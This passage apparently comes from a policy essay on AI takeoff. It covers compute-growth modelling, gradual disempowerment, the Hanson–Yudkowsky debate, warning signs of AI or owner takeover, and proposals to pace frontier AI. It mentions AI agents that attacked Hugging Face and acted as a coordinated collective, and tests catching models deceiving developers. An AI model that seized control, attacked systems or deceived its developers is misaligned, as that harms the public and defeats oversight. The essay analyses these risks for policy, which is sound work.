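K is the company's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses to make AI more capable. The exponent ε is ½, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. φ(F) is how much the company's own AI speeds up its research, and it rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

Under these equations, capability reaches about 0.3 after 12 months, 0.5 after 15 and 1 after 18. The curve is smooth, but half the progress comes in the last three months. A government that inspected the company once a year would find it less than a third of the way there at the first inspection, and the second inspection would come six months after capability had reached 1.

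A government needs to know how long it has between noticing a change and losing the chance to respond, and a row label such as "abrupt" or "gradual" doesn't show this. The time available depends on the government's own speed as well as the AI's.

### Losing control without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the world through steady, modest improvements in AI, without any system that seeks power. This scenario does not fit neatly into the columns.

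They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and the state taxes data centres instead, that reason weakens. An army of machines has no soldiers who might side with protesters. Companies that sell mainly to other companies' AI systems have less need to please human shoppers. Each step can be sensible on its own, as when a firm replaces its accountant with a cheaper, more accurate program.

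This scenario belongs at the bottom right of the grid because the machines follow instructions. But it ends with people no longer in control, an outcome one would expect only on the left. This happens because the goals belong to institutions. A company pursues profit and a state pursues security whether people or machines do the work.

People could see this coming and use their votes and property rights to prevent it. Norway became rich from oil without its government losing interest in its citizens, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Many oil states that weren't stable democracies did much worse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time the harm is obvious, people will have lost the influence they need to correct it. The example of oil suggests that this danger is real, but not inevitable if strong institutions come first.

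### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed mainly about whether growth would happen inside one project or across an economy, though readers often think the dispute was about whether takeoff would be slow or fast.

Yudkowsky thought that one team's AI could improve itself until it was more capable than the rest of the world combined. An AI can rewrite the program that does the rewriting, which no company or country has been able to do with its people's brains. He also thought that a few deep insights into how minds work would matter more than a great store of knowledge, and that an improvement to one AI might be of little use to an AI built differently.

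Hanson answered with economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. Another change on that scale could cut the doubling time to a month or less, so he expected growth that would astonish anyone alive today. But no single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier transitions, because others copied the new methods and traded with whoever had them. Hanson expected AI to be similar because he thought intelligence depends mostly on a huge number of useful pieces of knowledge, which many people produce and exchange.

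Whether a fast-growing project overtakes the rest of the world can depend on how quickly others copy its improvements. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity and doubles its capacity every week, while everyone else doubles theirs every four weeks. The project matches the rest of the world after about 13 weeks. If everyone else can copy its improvements immediately, their capacity also doubles every week, and the project's share stays at a thousandth.

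Experience since 2008 partly contradicts both of them. The leading systems need data centres costing billions, which doesn't fit the idea of a small team succeeding with a brilliant program, and rivals soon learn one another's methods, as Hanson expected. But progress hasn't spread evenly across the economy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto considers two American companies so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up.

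*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the model, that country initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. The figure is only illustrative because it is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses about the gap.

Whether growth is concentrated in one project or spread across many also affects how much any one system's goals matter. If one project gets far ahead, the future may depend on the goals of its AI or its owner. If a hundred projects advance together, each has to bargain with the others, and a single badly trained system can do less damage. That doesn't protect people if all hundred share a fault because they copied the same training method.

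### Pictures of what is coming

Writers often describe takeoff with metaphors, which can imply an answer about motives that the writers haven't argued for. Amodei's favourite is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in his January essay and explained it as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, that work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly.

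Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes capability but doesn't specify motives. A country has interests and a foreign policy, so readers may think the geniuses share a will of their own. But geniuses who live in somebody else's data centre could also be a workforce that does what the owner says. This ambiguity is probably why Amodei can use the phrase in an essay about both rebellious AI and tyrannical governments.

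Amodei doesn't think the geniuses must be single-minded. He calls it a "hidden assumption" that AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reader objects that this is a carefully argued conclusion. "Hidden" is unfair, since people have argued for it at length. But the arguments from coherence and from power-seeking don't establish that AI will have a single narrow goal, so Amodei has good reason to doubt it.

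Genewein and colleagues' phrase "Cognitive Industrialization" suggests nearly the opposite. They compare AI to the machines that made cloth cheap. If the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by three-quarters each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Customers could buy such work from the cheapest supplier, as they buy electricity. This would happen even if the best systems stopped improving, because it involves only work that today's AI can already do.

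Calling takeoff "industrialization" assumes that AI systems, like electricity, have no goals of their own, because suppliers are interchangeable only if they have no stake in the result. If the Hugging Face agents are any guide, buyers may have to check that assumption. The term also sounds gradual, although a thousandfold fall in cost every five years is much faster than any in the history of textile manufacturing.

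Other descriptions put more emphasis on either speed or motives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". This comparison describes only speed, since a chain reaction has no motives. Amodei has called the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "fanatically devoted collective". Some of them did sacrifice their own test runs for the others, but fanatics don't usually back down when their standing instructions change, and OpenAI's later experiment suggests that such a change can make attacks far rarer.

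### What people would notice first

The scenarios seem likely to start with different events, so it could be useful to try to tell them apart before it is too late. However, some of the differences would be hard to see from outside a laboratory.

| Scenario | Likely first signs | Most useful measures |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes control | AI does a fast-growing share of AI research, and tests catch models deceiving their developers | Limits on compute and pacing of research, in place beforehand, and work on the systems' goals |
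| An owner takes control | A company or state keeps its best models to itself, and very few people decide how to use them | Checks on the people who direct AI |
| Systems slip out of control over years | The economy speeds up, and similar incidents recur in systems already in use | Work on the systems' goals, with tests of every generation |
| AI spreads like electricity | Adoption is uneven, and productivity rises years after the tools appear | Ordinary rules on liability, employment and official use |
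| Gradual disempowerment | Wages make up a shrinking share of income and tax revenue | Checks on companies and governments that no longer need people |

For the top row of the grid, Sarma and colleagues think the most important thing to track is AI's part in AI research. They suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of that research, or if it can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Anthropic's self-reported figure of 26 per cent is about halfway to the 50 per cent threshold. Sarma and colleagues also warn that more automation doesn't guarantee faster results, since a company may need it just to maintain its present pace.

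A secretive laboratory whose research is speeding up could be the start of either abrupt scenario. To tell which, someone inside would have to find out whether the AI still follows its instructions and who is giving them. This is a good reason to have independent evaluators inside the companies. Economic statistics would be nearly useless, because the takeoff might be over before they changed.

The measures can also work against one another. Limits on compute make it harder to run millions of fast copies, but if a government enforces them by licensing only two or three data centres, whoever controls those centres gains power. Better control over what AI systems pursue helps protect against systems with their own goals, but it also gives an ambitious owner systems that obey more reliably. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slowing research would delay useful products without preventing much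 harm.

### Plans to slow the frontier

Proposals to pause AI when it becomes dangerous are several years old. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a law requiring developers to test their models and stop if they find dangerous capabilities. In the summer of 2026, the idea gained support inside the industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They complained that no company or country dares to slow down alone, which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

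In September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons correspond to the two questions. On speed, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. On goals, he fears that a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

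Amodei proposes that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

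### What a delay can buy

Gan tries to work out when that is true. In his model a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The chance of catastrophe in any month is:

hazard = (danger of running the present model + danger of advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of advancing, but running existing systems remains dangerous, so time alone gives little protection. The value of a pause depends on how much S grows during it, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

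Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 1 per cent a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without protection would be about 57 times that limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times, which takes at least 17 months even with all of the company's compute. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, it would need more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

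He finds that the company benefits from working on safety first and then carrying out the same development it would have done anyway. Compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for more safety research. One version of this plan cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even at the lowest research productivity that lets the company keep both promises. Under that version, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

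The 75 per cent figure and several other inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results show how the quantities depend on one another, not how dangerous AI is. Gan also assumes the catastrophe is a loss of control to systems with unintended goals. If the danger is instead an AI's owner who wants power, research that makes AI more obedient wouldn't halve the risk even once.

### The waiting period

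On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the general pace of the field. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would mean that for 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to advance the next ones, except for work on safety. Amodei would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute, but gave no values for the thresholds.

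Anthropic will begin with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it might lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days nearly worthless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop, and he now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close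 to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company can keep using its older models for research during each wait. In the AI Futures Project's example, the models used for research lag nine months behind the newest.

A fixed wait matters more as generations get shorter, and 14 days could nearly double a generation that took only two weeks. A compulsory wait also sets a minimum length for each generation, which by Ord's reasoning rules out infinite growth in a finite time. It would therefore do little to slow the present pace but more to limit the extreme forms of takeoff.

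Other critics reject pacing altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. Both criticisms depend on the view in the left column, because someone who expects systems to acquire dangerous goals however carefully companies train them will see little benefit in a few more months of care.

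### When only one side slows down

A pacing law in one country can also backfire. In Gan's model of two rival countries, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on the models used for research makes the leading country's AI safer but raises the risk to the world if the other country keeps racing. Both measures slow the leader most near the end, when systems are already very capable and the follower can catch up. Slowing the follower's research, or the spread of ideas to it, gives the leader more time. Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China follows the same reasoning, though doing so is unlikely to make China more willing to cooperate. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China.

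If the two countries did agree to pause, the agreement would become harder to keep over time. AI capability would stay the same while the stock of chips kept growing, so a country that secretly resumed research could catch up sooner. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of a pause, but under 6 months if it resumed after two years, which would leave the other side less time to find out and respond. If the treaty also limited new chips, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

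In his example, both countries gain enough to pay for the necessary monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost month 32. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes a pause from 2035 to 2040.
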